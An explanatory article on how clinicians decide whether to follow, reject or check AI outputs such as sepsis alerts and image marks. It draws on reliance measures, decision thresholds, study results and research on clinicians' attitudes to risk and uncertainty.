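# How clinicians decide whether to act on AI outputs, and how to make those decisions safer

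## AI outputs, reliance and what makes a clinical decision risky

Clinical AI systems analyse patient data and present the results to a doctor, nurse or other clinician, who decides whether to act on them. An AI output is anything such a system presents for that decision, such as an alert, a risk score, a mark on an image, a suggested diagnosis or plan, or drafted text. The clinician can follow a wrong output or reject a correct one, and either mistake can harm the patient.

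The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to reviewer. Clinicians who once wrote a diagnosis or a message from scratch now accept, reject or revise an AI-generated version. This depends on clinicians reviewing well and consistently, which AHRQ warns they do not always do.

Many clinicians already use AI in their work. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of those who answered the question on use named at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, puts use at 81%, but that includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common use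 was summarising research and standards of care (39%), followed by writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), summarising charts (28%) and drafting replies to patients (19%). Only 17% reported using AI to assist with diagnosis. All of these figures are self-reported.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation and 11 concerned administration and documentation. Most of what researchers know about clinicians and AI therefore comes from studies of diagnostic interpretation, a use that fewer than one in five physicians report.

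### The kinds of AI output

| AI output | Clinical example | What the clinician can do | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | A warning that a new prescription interacts with a drug the patient already takes | Withdraw the order, change it, override the alert, or click past it unread | Look the drug up in a reference |
| Risk score | A figure in the record for the chance that a ward patient will develop sepsis | Treat, order tests, set the score aside, or never open it | Examine the patient again; one case cannot confirm the figure |
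| Mark on an image | An outline around a suspected brain haemorrhage on a head CT | Accept the finding, correct its extent, dismiss it, or overlook it | Look at the same spot on the scan |
| Suggested diagnosis or plan | An answer to a question about a skin disease, with cited sources | Adopt it, adapt it, reject it, or skim past it | Read the sources and compare them with the patient |
| Drafted text | A reply to a patient's message, or a summary of a long chart | Use it as it stands, edit it, discard it, or miss an error inside it | Compare it with the record |

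An AI output is easier to check when the evidence for it is close at hand. A mark on an image sits directly on the evidence. In *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, a radiologist reviewed false AI marks on chest radiographs and found that common causes were shadows of the nipple, the breast, the shoulder blade and blood vessels seen end-on. A trained reader can often recognise these shadows on a second look.

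A sepsis score is much harder to judge. If it gives a patient a 30% risk and the patient stays well, the score may still have been right, because seven in ten such patients should stay well. Only outcomes across many patients can show whether the scores are accurate. In drafted text, omissions are harder to spot than false statements. Someone who knows the patient may notice a false statement in a chart summary, but to find a missing allergy, the clinician has to read the chart, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

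### Following and rejecting, rightly and wrongly

Reliance means letting an AI output change or settle a clinical decision. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) sorts each decision by whether the output was correct and whether the person followed it. The usual terms for reliance fit into the four resulting categories.

| | Clinician follows the output | Clinician does not follow the output |
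|---|---|---|
| **Output correct** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance, if the output would have improved the decision |
| **Output wrong** | Over-reliance, leading to a commission error or an omission error | Appropriate reliance: the clinician resists the error |

A commission error is a wrong action the clinician takes because the system advised it. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10%. An omission error is a needed action the clinician misses because the system did not prompt it. Both errors belong in the same cell because the clinician goes along with a system that is wrong.

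Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that taking the advice is the best option. A clinician can likewise trust a system in general but reject its output for a particular patient. This is one reason to be cautious about simply trying to raise clinicians' trust. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and suggested that research should aim for trust that matches the quality of the advice.

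Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without adequate checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists it among the reasons people avoid AI advice. Automation bias makes over-reliance more likely and algorithm aversion makes under-reliance more likely, but a clinician can make either error without having the tendency. For example, a careful clinician can check a wrong output properly and still find it convincing.

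Clinicians also can't tell from how certain they feel which cell a decision belongs in. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. Their confidence rose with the system, even in cases where their answer changed from correct to incorrect.

### Why a silent system can mislead

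An AI system also influences decisions when it shows nothing. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured this effect with older, alert-based software. The researchers asked 120 medical students near the end of their degrees to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each case contained one dangerous prescribing error, and the students could consult a drug reference on screen. They were told that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always double-check.

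Students missed the dangerous prescription in 49.1% of cases when they had no alert system, 8.3% when the system correctly warned them, and 77.8% when it was running but failed to warn them. They therefore did worse with a system that failed to warn them than with no system. False alerts were similarly harmful. Students withheld a safe medicine in 64.3% of cases when an alert wrongly warned against it, compared with 7.4% when they had no system. Lyell and colleagues also count the 8.3% as omission errors, but under-reliance describes it better because the students were overriding a correct alert. These were students working in a simulation, so the comparison between conditions is useful but the percentages do not carry over to a hospital ward.

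In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) propose the term "AI omission trust" for the habit of treating a missing alert or a low score as proof of safety. Their paper is conceptual and reports no new data. In one of its examples, a system detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. To add some invented numbers, if 20 of 1,000 patients have a nodule and the system also marks a tenth of the healthy films, it will leave 883 films unmarked, one of which will contain a nodule. An unmarked film is therefore real evidence of health, and some reassurance is reasonable. But the patient with the missed nodule now depends entirely on the radiologist's own reading, and a reassured radiologist can spend less time on it. Karraz and Shahin point out that the incident record will then show a human error and no trace of the AI system.

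There are signs that clinicians do interpret silence this way. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, many readers assumed that the commercial software was tuned for high sensitivity, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might miss. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* also reports that automated advice seems most influential when the advice is that a case is normal.

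### Three meanings of "risk"

A clinician who calls it risky to follow an AI output could be referring to expected harm, uncertainty or their own risk attitude. Expected harm is the average damage a choice could do, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Uncertainty is how widely the outcomes could vary. Risk attitude is a person's stable tendency to prefer or avoid options with uncertain outcomes.

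Two choices can have the same expected harm but different uncertainty. In an invented example, a scan shows a doubtful finding. A biopsy causes every patient two days of discomfort. Waiting does most patients no harm, but one in 100 has a disease that, if found late, takes away 200 days of health. The expected harm is two days for either choice, but the harm from waiting is much less predictable. Because the averages are equal, a clinician who prefers the biopsy for its predictability is expressing a risk attitude.

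Now suppose a reliable AI output lowers the chance of disease to one in 200. Waiting then has an expected harm of one day, half that of the biopsy. A clinician who still orders the biopsy accepts an extra day of expected harm for the average patient to avoid a rare bad outcome. The patient may want that trade, but it helps to know whether the choice reflects the patient's preference or the clinician's. The AI output changed the probability of disease, and therefore the expected harm, but not anyone's attitude to risk. Trust is also an attitude, which Strong and colleagues define as a willingness to accept vulnerability under uncertainty.

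Rejecting an AI output carries an expected harm, even though it can feel safe because it leaves the clinician's own judgement in place. The *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested software for detecting bleeding inside the skull on 3,902 emergency head scans. Experts confirmed 176 haemorrhages. The algorithms flagged 24 that the first radiologist had missed, including eight that a second radiologist also missed.

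When a radiologist has seen nothing on such a scan and the software then marks a possible bleed, following the mark means only looking again, not starting treatment. The false marks in the comparison were often easy to dismiss, so the second look usually takes little effort, while ignoring a true mark could leave a bleeding patient untreated. Rejecting the mark without a second look therefore carries more expected harm, even if the radiologist trusts the software very little. The count of missed bleeds may also be too low, because experts re-examined only the scans on which some reader or algorithm had reported a finding.

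AI outputs are not generally more reliable than clinicians' judgement. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* examined 86 disagreements between an AI tool and the majority of radiologists reading X-rays of children with brittle bones, and the radiologists were right in 76. Sometimes AI and radiologists each catch what the other misses. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, an AI system would have ruled out 223 breast cancers on screening mammograms, although radiologists had recalled 141 of those women for further tests. It also kept for human reading 66 cancers that radiologists had missed.

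### Measuring both errors

Schemmer and colleagues designed a pair of measures that keep the two errors apart. The person first decides alone, then sees the AI output, then makes a final decision. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person needed help and the AI system could provide it:

**RAIR = cases where the clinician was first wrong, the AI was right and the clinician ended up right ÷ all cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI was right**

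Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the AI output could do damage:

**RSR = cases where the clinician was first right, the AI was wrong and the clinician stayed right ÷ all cases where the clinician was first right and the AI was wrong**

Take an invented set of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses.

| Clinician's first answer | AI output | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
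| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

RAIR is 12/20, or 60%, and the eight uncorrected cases are under-reliance. RSR is 7/10, or 70%, and the three spoiled cases are over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person's first answer and the AI output agree, because nobody can tell from an unchanged answer whether the person relied on the AI or their own judgement.

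Perfect scores on both measures are probably unattainable. Schemmer and colleagues note that if nothing distinguishes a wrong output from a correct one, the best policy is to follow either the person or the AI, whichever is right more often. Judging case by case helps only when the errors have a pattern that a person can recognise, such as false marks on nipple shadows.

Average accuracy does not show any of this. The clinician in the table improved from 70% to 79%, but two colleagues could reach the same 79% on the same cases in very different ways.

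| | Wrong answers corrected (of 20) | Right answers kept (of 10) | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 12 | 7 | 60% | 70% | 79% |
| Clinician B | 19 | 0 | 95% | 0% | 79% |
| Clinician C | 9 | 10 | 45% | 100% | 79% |

Clinician B gives up every correct answer that the AI system contradicts. If the system performs worse at another hospital, B's accuracy will fall with it. Clinician C rejects every wrong output, but also more than half of the useful ones. Training that helped one of them could make the other worse. Average accuracy combines such gains and losses for real physicians too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians AI answers to dermatology questions, and average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 answers from wrong to right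 and 23 from right to wrong.

The rate of agreement with the AI system is no better a guide. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten decisions made with a system that is right in seven. A person who follows seven of its outputs and overrides three has an agreement rate of 70%. If the person follows the seven correct outputs, all ten final decisions are right. If the person follows the three wrong outputs and four of the correct ones, only four decisions are right. Accuracy can therefore range from 40% to 100% at the same agreement rate.

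RAIR and RSR also have practical limits. They require a record of the clinician's judgement before seeing the AI output, but many clinicians see the output together with the case. They also count every error equally, so a missed brain haemorrhage weighs the same as an unnecessary follow-up scan.

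## When acting on an AI output is worth the risk

Whether to act on an AI output depends on how likely the disease is given that output, how much treatment would help a patient who has the disease, and how much it would harm a patient who doesn't. Decision theory combines these quantities into a rule for when to treat. Few clinicians work through the rule at the bedside, but it can be used to judge their decisions.

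### The action threshold

The action threshold is the probability of disease above which treating does more good than harm on average. US physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer first described it in 1975, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*.

The derivation, which *The threshold model revisited* sets out, starts from four possible outcomes: the patient has the disease or doesn't, and the clinician treats or doesn't. Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, meaning how much better that patient does with treatment than without. Let H be the net harm of treating a patient who doesn't have it. If the probability of disease is p, treating brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. Treating is the better choice when the benefit is larger:

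**p × B > (1 − p) × H**

Solving for p gives the threshold:

**Treat if p > H ÷ (H + B)**

The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B. If treatment helps a sick patient nine times as much as it hurts a healthy one, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. If the benefit and the harm are equal, it is 50%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

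Pauker and Kassirer's *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980) added the option of testing first. If the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, the clinician withholds treatment. If it is above a higher "test-treatment" threshold, the clinician treats without testing. In between, the clinician tests and goes by the result. An alert too weak to justify treatment can therefore still justify a blood test or a bedside visit.

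### What an alert does to the probability

Take an invented alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It fires for 80% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 85% of patients without it (its specificity). Sepsis affects 5% of the patients on the ward. Among 2,000 patients, the results would be:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total | Probability of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
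| Alert | 80 | 285 | 365 | 22% |
| No alert | 20 | 1,615 | 1,635 | 1% |

The alert raises the probability of sepsis from 5% to only about 22%, because patients without sepsis are so much more common that they account for most of the alerts. That justifies a treatment with a 10% threshold, such as a fairly safe antibiotic, but not one with a 50% threshold, such as a risky operation to remove the source of infection.

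Bayes' rule works for any starting probability. The clinician converts the probability to odds and multiplies by the likelihood ratio, which for this alert is 80% ÷ 15%, or 5.3. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 5.3 gives odds of 0.28 to 1, or a probability of 22%. When the alert does not fire, the likelihood ratio is 20% ÷ 85%, or 0.24.

These ratios also determine when the alert can change a decision. Suppose the treatment threshold is a 10% chance of sepsis. If the clinician's estimate from other evidence is below about 2%, an alert still leaves it under 10%. If the estimate is above about 32%, the absence of an alert still leaves it over 10%. The alert can change the decision only when the estimate falls between those two figures, which are Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds for a test that has no risk or cost of its own.

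### Predictive values of a deployed alert

Real sepsis alerts perform about as modestly as the invented one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The developer, Epic Systems, reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals used it. The researchers analysed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems and set the alert cut-off at each system to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

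| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis during the stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores followed by sepsis within 12 hours | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% |

The two bottom rows cover different time periods. A patient whose score crosses the cut-off has a 13% to 26% chance of developing sepsis at some point in that stay, which is above a 10% threshold at all four sites. But a nurse looking at one high score may want to know whether the patient will develop sepsis this shift. The chance of sepsis appearing within 12 hours of a high score is 3% to 5%, so staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 high scores for each such case. That could justify a quick look at the patient,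 which does almost no harm, but not a treatment with a 10% threshold.

The absence of a sepsis alert is less reassuring than it seems. Between 97% and 99% of patients who stayed below the cut-off never developed sepsis, but most patients never do. In Oregon, the risk was about 3% for patients with low scores, compared with 6.4% overall. By design, the alert also missed 40% of sepsis cases at every site.

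The true figures could be somewhat worse. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and the alerts were already live, so an alert could have prompted the orders that later made it look correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates were similar to historical rates, so a large effect from this is less likely. They did not measure whether the alert improved patients' outcomes.

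### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the odds by the full likelihood ratio is correct only if the alert brings evidence the clinician has not already used. Suppose a clinician has noticed a patient's fever, fast pulse and low blood pressure and put the chance of sepsis at 20%. The invented alert then fires because of the same three signs. If the clinician gives it full weight, odds of 1 to 4 become 1.33 to 1, and the probability rises to 57%. It should have stayed at 20%, because the alert added no new evidence.

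Double counting can turn a good decision into a bad one. At an estimate of 57%, the clinician would give a treatment with a 50% threshold, although the evidence supports only 20%. But if the system uses the same signs and gives no alert, a clinician who double counts would lower the estimate from 20% to about 6% and withhold a treatment with a 10% threshold.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake, which it calls correlation neglect. In the model, an AI output helps only if the value of its new information exceeds the harm from double counting what the person already knew. When the person and the AI system share little information, the person benefits despite double counting. With moderate overlap, the output improves decisions if the system is strong but worsens them if it is weak. With high overlap, the person does better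 without the output, however good the system becomes. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would never be worse off for seeing the output. An experiment summarised in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) suggests that radiologists do neglect the overlap, although they also give AI predictions too little weight.

To avoid counting the same evidence twice, a clinician needs to know what goes into the score. The first version of the Epic model, for example, used antibiotics as a predictor. If a doctor suspected infection and started antibiotics, a later rise in the score could have reflected that suspicion. The second version appears to add more to what clinicians already suspect. Wong and colleagues also measured it against the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. Its accuracy fell only slightly, and at the typical site its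 correct warnings came a few hours before that first order. But some of those clinicians may have been worried before they ordered anything, so the alert did not necessarily give them new information.

### When the clinician and the AI disagree

An AI system that is right in 90% of cases is not right in 90% of its disagreements with a clinician. Suppose the question is yes or no, the clinician is right in 80% of cases, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases:

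| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 72 | 18 |
| **AI wrong** | 8 | 2 |

The clinician and the AI system disagree in 26 cases, and the AI system is right in 18 of them, or 69%. Most of its correct answers are in cases where the clinician is also right, so they don't disagree in those cases.

The 69% is an average over two kinds of disagreement. Suppose that the AI system and the clinician are each equally accurate in patients with and without the disease. The probability of disease then depends on who thinks the patient is ill and how common the disease is:

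| | Half of patients have the disease | One in ten has the disease |
|---|---|---|
| AI positive, clinician negative | 69% | 20% |
| AI negative, clinician positive | 31% | 5% |

The clinician should compare these figures with the action threshold instead of asking who is more likely to be right. Suppose the treatment has a 10% threshold. If the disease is the rarer one and only the AI system finds it, the chance of disease is 20%, so the clinician should treat even though the AI system is wrong four times in five. If half of patients have the disease and only the clinician finds it, the AI system is probably right, but the 31% chance of disease is still enough to treat. None of these disagreements would justify a toxic treatment with an 80% threshold.

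Errors are rarely independent, since a blurred scan is hard for both the clinician and the AI system. If both are wrong in six of the 100 cases instead of two, they disagree only 18 times, and the AI system is right in 14 of those, or 78%. When errors overlap more, the more accurate party is more likely to be right in a disagreement. But agreement is less reassuring, because 7% of the answers they agree on are now wrong, up from 3%.

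Case difficulty can matter even more. Suppose the same AI system is right in 95% of routine cases and 70% of unusual ones, and one case in five is unusual. Its overall accuracy is still 90%. If the clinician is right in 80% of both kinds, the AI is still right in 69% of their disagreements overall, but that figure is 83% in routine cases and only 37% in unusual ones. A clinician who can tell that a patient is unusual should therefore favor their own judgment when they disagree with the AI.

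The share of disagreements in which the AI system was right varies enormously between studies:

| Images | Disagreements | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Heart CT scans, checked for lung clots | 17 | 71% |
| Mammograms, junior residents | 838 | 67% |
| Mammograms, consultants | 319 | 55% |
| X-rays after an injury | 144 | 53% |
| X-rays of children with brittle bones | 86 | 12% |
| Chest CT scans, checked for lung nodules | 546 | Under 1% |

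*Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography* reported the clots in scans taken to examine the heart, where a radiologist could easily overlook a clot in the lung. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the disagreements included differences over a nodule's size or location, and an adjudicating radiologist sided with the original report in all but two of them. The injury figure is calculated from the totals in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, where the software and the radiologists using it were almost equally accurate.

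The mammogram figures come from *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025). When the AI system and a consultant disagreed, how often the AI system was right depended on which of them suspected cancer. When the AI system did and the consultant did not, it was right in 157 of 236 readings (67%). In the reverse case, it was right in only 17 of 83 (20%). Half of the women in this study had cancer. Few do in ordinary screening, so a much larger share of the cases that only the AI system flagged would be false alarms.

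An AI tool can help clinicians even when it is less accurate than they are. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, the tool read 74.8% of examinations correctly and the radiologists 83.4%, but the radiologists' accuracy rose to 90.7% when they used the tool. When they changed their answer on an image to match the tool, the change was correct 83% of the time, so they could apparently tell when the tool was right. The study had no group that reread the images without AI, so some of the gain could have come from the second reading.

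### When to check an output

Clinicians often have a third choice besides accepting or rejecting an output, which is to check it. Checking takes time, so it is worth doing only when it can be expected to prevent more harm than it costs:

**Check if error rate × chance that the check finds the error × harm avoided > cost of checking**

The rule requires measuring harm and time on the same scale, which is crude but hard to avoid. Suppose an AI system drafts medication lists and one in 20 contains an error. A check takes four minutes and finds 80% of errors, and each error it catches prevents harm equal to 180 minutes of staff time. The expected gain is 0.05 × 0.8 × 180, or 7.2 minutes, which is more than the four minutes the check takes, so the check is worth doing.

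Suppose the vendor now improves the system so that only one list in 50 contains an error. The expected gain from checking falls to 2.9 minutes, so a rational clinician stops checking. Among 1,000 patients, the old system made 50 errors, and the clinician caught 40 of them. The new system makes 20 errors, and all of them reach patients, compared with ten before. The number of errors reaching patients has doubled, even though the total loss in time and harm, measured in minutes, has fallen from 5.8 to 3.6 per list.

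People can usually choose how thoroughly to check an AI output. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how long to check and knows the tool's true error rate. As the tool improves, the worker spends less time checking, and the rate of uncaught errors stays the same. The improvement therefore saves time without making the work safer, until the tool is so good that checking is no longer worth the time. In Lijo's example, an uncaught error wastes ten hours, and an error that is present takes five minutes of checking to find, on average. Checking then stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong. To establish with 95% confidence that a tool is that good, someone would have to check 352 outputs and find no errors. The model isn't specific to medicine, and Lijo has not tested it on clinicians.

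Clinicians are most likely to miss errors that are rare and severe. Suppose one medication list in 2,000 contains a potentially fatal mistake. A clinician who has used 500 lists has a 78% chance of never having seen one, and will probably judge the tool by its trivial mistakes. But the same four-minute check is worthwhile if it prevents harm equal to more than 10,000 minutes (about 167 hours) of staff time, which a death surely exceeds. A clinician who puts the right numbers into the rule will keep checking, but won't learn those numbers from everyday experience.

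People also get worse at spotting errors as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that this can make a very accurate system harder to verify. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports an experiment in which participants looked for target letters with the help of boxes drawn by a mock AI system. As the boxes became more accurate, participants did better overall but more often accepted a box around the wrong letter. If a check finds only 40% of errors instead of 80%, its value halves, and a rational clinician has even less reason to do it. Looking for a better check would then make more sense than demanding more of the same one.

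Whether acting on an AI output is worth the risk also depends on whose effort and losses are counted. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs effort against the personal consequences of failure, while the institution weighs both differently. In this model, a worker with no bias and an accurate view of the AI system can still check less than the institution would want. A small difference in the ability to catch errors can separate a worker who checks carefully from one who accepts everything. Clinicians may therefore check too little without any mistake in reasoning, when the effort of checking falls on them and the benefit goes to the patient.

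### Where the rule is hard to apply

All of these calculations require the AI system's accuracy in the clinician's own hospital, which is often unknown. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent studies of the first Epic sepsis model and found an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the invented sepsis alert had a local sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 70%, it would raise the probability of sepsis from 5% to only 9.5%, too low to justify the antibiotic with the 10% threshold.

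A score may also be poorly calibrated, meaning that it doesn't match how often patients with that score have the condition. At Emory, 25% of the patients whose Epic score reached 37 or more developed sepsis, so a clinician who read 37 as a 37% risk would have overestimated it. The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. A score of 30 would have been above the study's cut-off in Michigan and Oregon but below it at Emory and MetroHealth. A hospital can correct for both problems only if it compares scores with outcomes in its own patients.

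B and H depend on what the patient cares about. Suppose one patient considers the benefit of a treatment nine times as large as its harm, and another, who dreads the side effects, considers it only three times as large. Their thresholds are 10% and 25%, so if the alert puts both at 22%, only the first should have the treatment. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that researchers have not agreed on the best way to determine a threshold, so in practice clinicians estimate it, and their own attitude to risk can affect the estimate along with the patient's values.

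Urgency changes both rules. A sicker patient loses more from going without treatment, so B rises and the threshold falls. Checking also becomes riskier because it can delay treatment. The time available varies widely, even for the same alert. In Wong and colleagues' study, half of the correctly flagged patients in Oregon met the criteria for sepsis more than ten hours after the alert, leaving enough time to examine the patient and repeat a blood test. At Emory, a quarter met them within about 40 minutes. For a patient like that, it can be right to start a fairly safe treatment before checking the alert, then stop the treatment if the check finds nothing.

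## How clinicians' attitudes to risk and uncertainty affect their decisions

Two clinicians can agree on how likely a disease is but disagree about whether to treat it, perhaps because one worries more about missing the disease and the other about harming a healthy patient. Researchers have measured such differences since at least the 1980s and compared them with how doctors admit, test and treat patients. Much less is known about whether these differences affect how clinicians use AI outputs.

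### Measuring attitudes to risk and uncertainty

Most studies measure these attitudes with questionnaires in which clinicians rate how much they agree with a list of statements. One of the most established for physicians is the Physicians' Reactions to Uncertainty scale, developed by Martha Gerrity and colleagues. Its 15 items cover anxiety about uncertainty, concern about bad outcomes, reluctance to tell patients about uncertainty, and reluctance to tell other physicians about mistakes. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the German version of the Physicians' Reaction to Uncertainty* (Zybarth, Inhestern and Bergelt, 2025) lists them all.

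| Measure | What it captures | Sample item, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking scale | Appetite for risk in life generally | Enjoys taking risks |
| Question on clinical risk-taking | Willingness to take risks with treatment | Would recommend a new or controversial treatment |
| Gerrity's scale | Discomfort with uncertainty, and reluctance to disclose it | Usually feels anxious when unsure of a diagnosis |
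| Fear-of-malpractice scale | Worry about being sued | Feels the threat of lawsuits in everyday practice |
| Sure-or-uncertain choices | Preference between a certain and a risky outcome for a patient | Would choose a sure benefit over a gamble on a larger one |

A clinician can score high on one measure and low on another. For example, someone who enjoys mountaineering may still worry about an uncertain diagnosis. The question on clinical risk-taking comes from the study protocol *Assessing therapeutic decisions in generalized myasthenia gravis* (2025), which includes it because people's risk-taking varies between situations. A risk attitude may therefore be less stable than the usual definition implies.

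For the last measure in the table, clinicians make choices instead of giving ratings. In an invented example, one treatment gives a patient five more years of life for certain, and another gives an even chance of ten years or none. The average benefit is the same, so a clinician who picks the certain option is averse to risk. In a second question, clinicians choose between a sure loss and a gamble on a larger one, because many people who avoid risk when choosing between gains will gamble to avoid a loss.

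### Risk attitudes in decisions without AI

Emergency physicians who dislike risk appear to admit and scan more patients, according to research summarised in *Medical decision‐making under risk and uncertainty* (Yang, Hanoch and colleagues, 2025). Pines and colleagues found that risk-averse physicians were more likely than risk-seeking ones to admit patients with acute chest pain and to order CT scans of their coronary arteries. They found a similar pattern for imaging of abdominal pain. Tubbs and colleagues reported that risk-seeking physicians admitted fewer of the patients with chest symptoms who turned out not to be having a heart attack. That would spare patients an unnecessary stay, but the finding doesn't show whether the same physicians also sent home more patients who were having a heart attack.

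A much larger study found only a weak association. Smulowitz, Burke and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department*, linked a survey of 691 emergency clinicians in Massachusetts to records of 392,676 visits. They compared the number of patients each clinician admitted with the number expected from the patients' ages, diagnoses and other characteristics. Clinicians who scored higher for risk-taking admitted slightly fewer patients than expected, but the correlation was only −0.09, so risk-taking scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation between clinicians. Stress from uncertainty, fear of malpractice and the need for a definite answer had no significant association with admissions. Even the result for risk-taking could be due to chance, since its p-value was 0.04 and the researchers tested four scales.

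The clinicians differed in how many patients they admitted, with the middle half admitting between 36% and 48%. But those who admitted many patients with one condition did not reliably admit many with another, which is hard to explain by a single attitude to risk. The clinicians completed the survey in 2020, at least two years after the visits. If their attitudes had changed in the meantime, the true association could be stronger than the one measured.

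Attitudes seem to matter more when doctors judge written cases. In *Are more experienced clinicians better able to tolerate uncertainty and manage risks?* (2019), Lawton, Robinson and colleagues gave four written cases to doctors in three English emergency departments and analysed 90 responses. In one case, a 27-year-old man had a fever, a sore throat and a headache, but no stiff neck. The doctors rated four plans for him, from sending him back to his family doctor to admitting him and starting treatment for sepsis.

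More experienced doctors preferred less cautious plans (a correlation of 0.47) and were more at ease with uncertainty (0.50). Ten extra years in emergency medicine were associated with plans about 0.4 points less cautious on the five-point scale of risk-taking. Greater ease with uncertainty accounted for about a quarter of the association between experience and less cautious plans. Lawton and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors also recognise familiar patterns more quickly. But doctors who find uncertainty stressful may leave emergency medicine, so experience may not have made the others more tolerant. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so the results can't show whether the less cautious plans were safer.

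To study the decision to go ahead with surgery, Yang and colleagues asked 96 anaesthetists at two English hospital trusts to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to give the anaesthetic in three cases. The average ratings were 88 for removing organs from a brain-dead donor, 76 for repairing a hernia in an obese man with kidney disease, and 79 for an emergency operation on the airway of a choking child.

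Anaesthetists who found uncertainty more stressful were less willing to proceed. A stress score ten points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, was associated with willingness about two points lower. The same increase in the score for tendency to feel regret was associated with willingness about three points lower, although the regret questionnaire was not very reliable. Women were at least ten points less willing than men, and differences in stress or regret did not explain the gap. Whether the anaesthetists preferred sure or uncertain outcomes made no significant difference, but that measure sorted people into four groups using only two answers, so it may have been too crude to detect an effect.

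The case of the choking child also shows why it can be hard to tell which choice is more cautious. Declining would spare the anaesthetist a frightening procedure, but the surgeon had said there was no time to reach an operating theatre. Answers for this case ranged from 0 to 100 and varied more than those for the other two cases.

These studies suggest that discomfort with uncertainty affects what clinicians say they would do, but they give little reason to expect that a questionnaire can predict how a particular clinician treats real patients. *Association of Self-reported Primary Care Physician Tolerance for Uncertainty* (2022) likewise describes earlier findings on uncertainty and the use of health services as mixed. *An Evaluation of Risk Attitudes and Risk Tolerance in Emergency Medicine Residents* (2019) notes that nobody has established how risk-averse an emergency medicine trainee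 should be.

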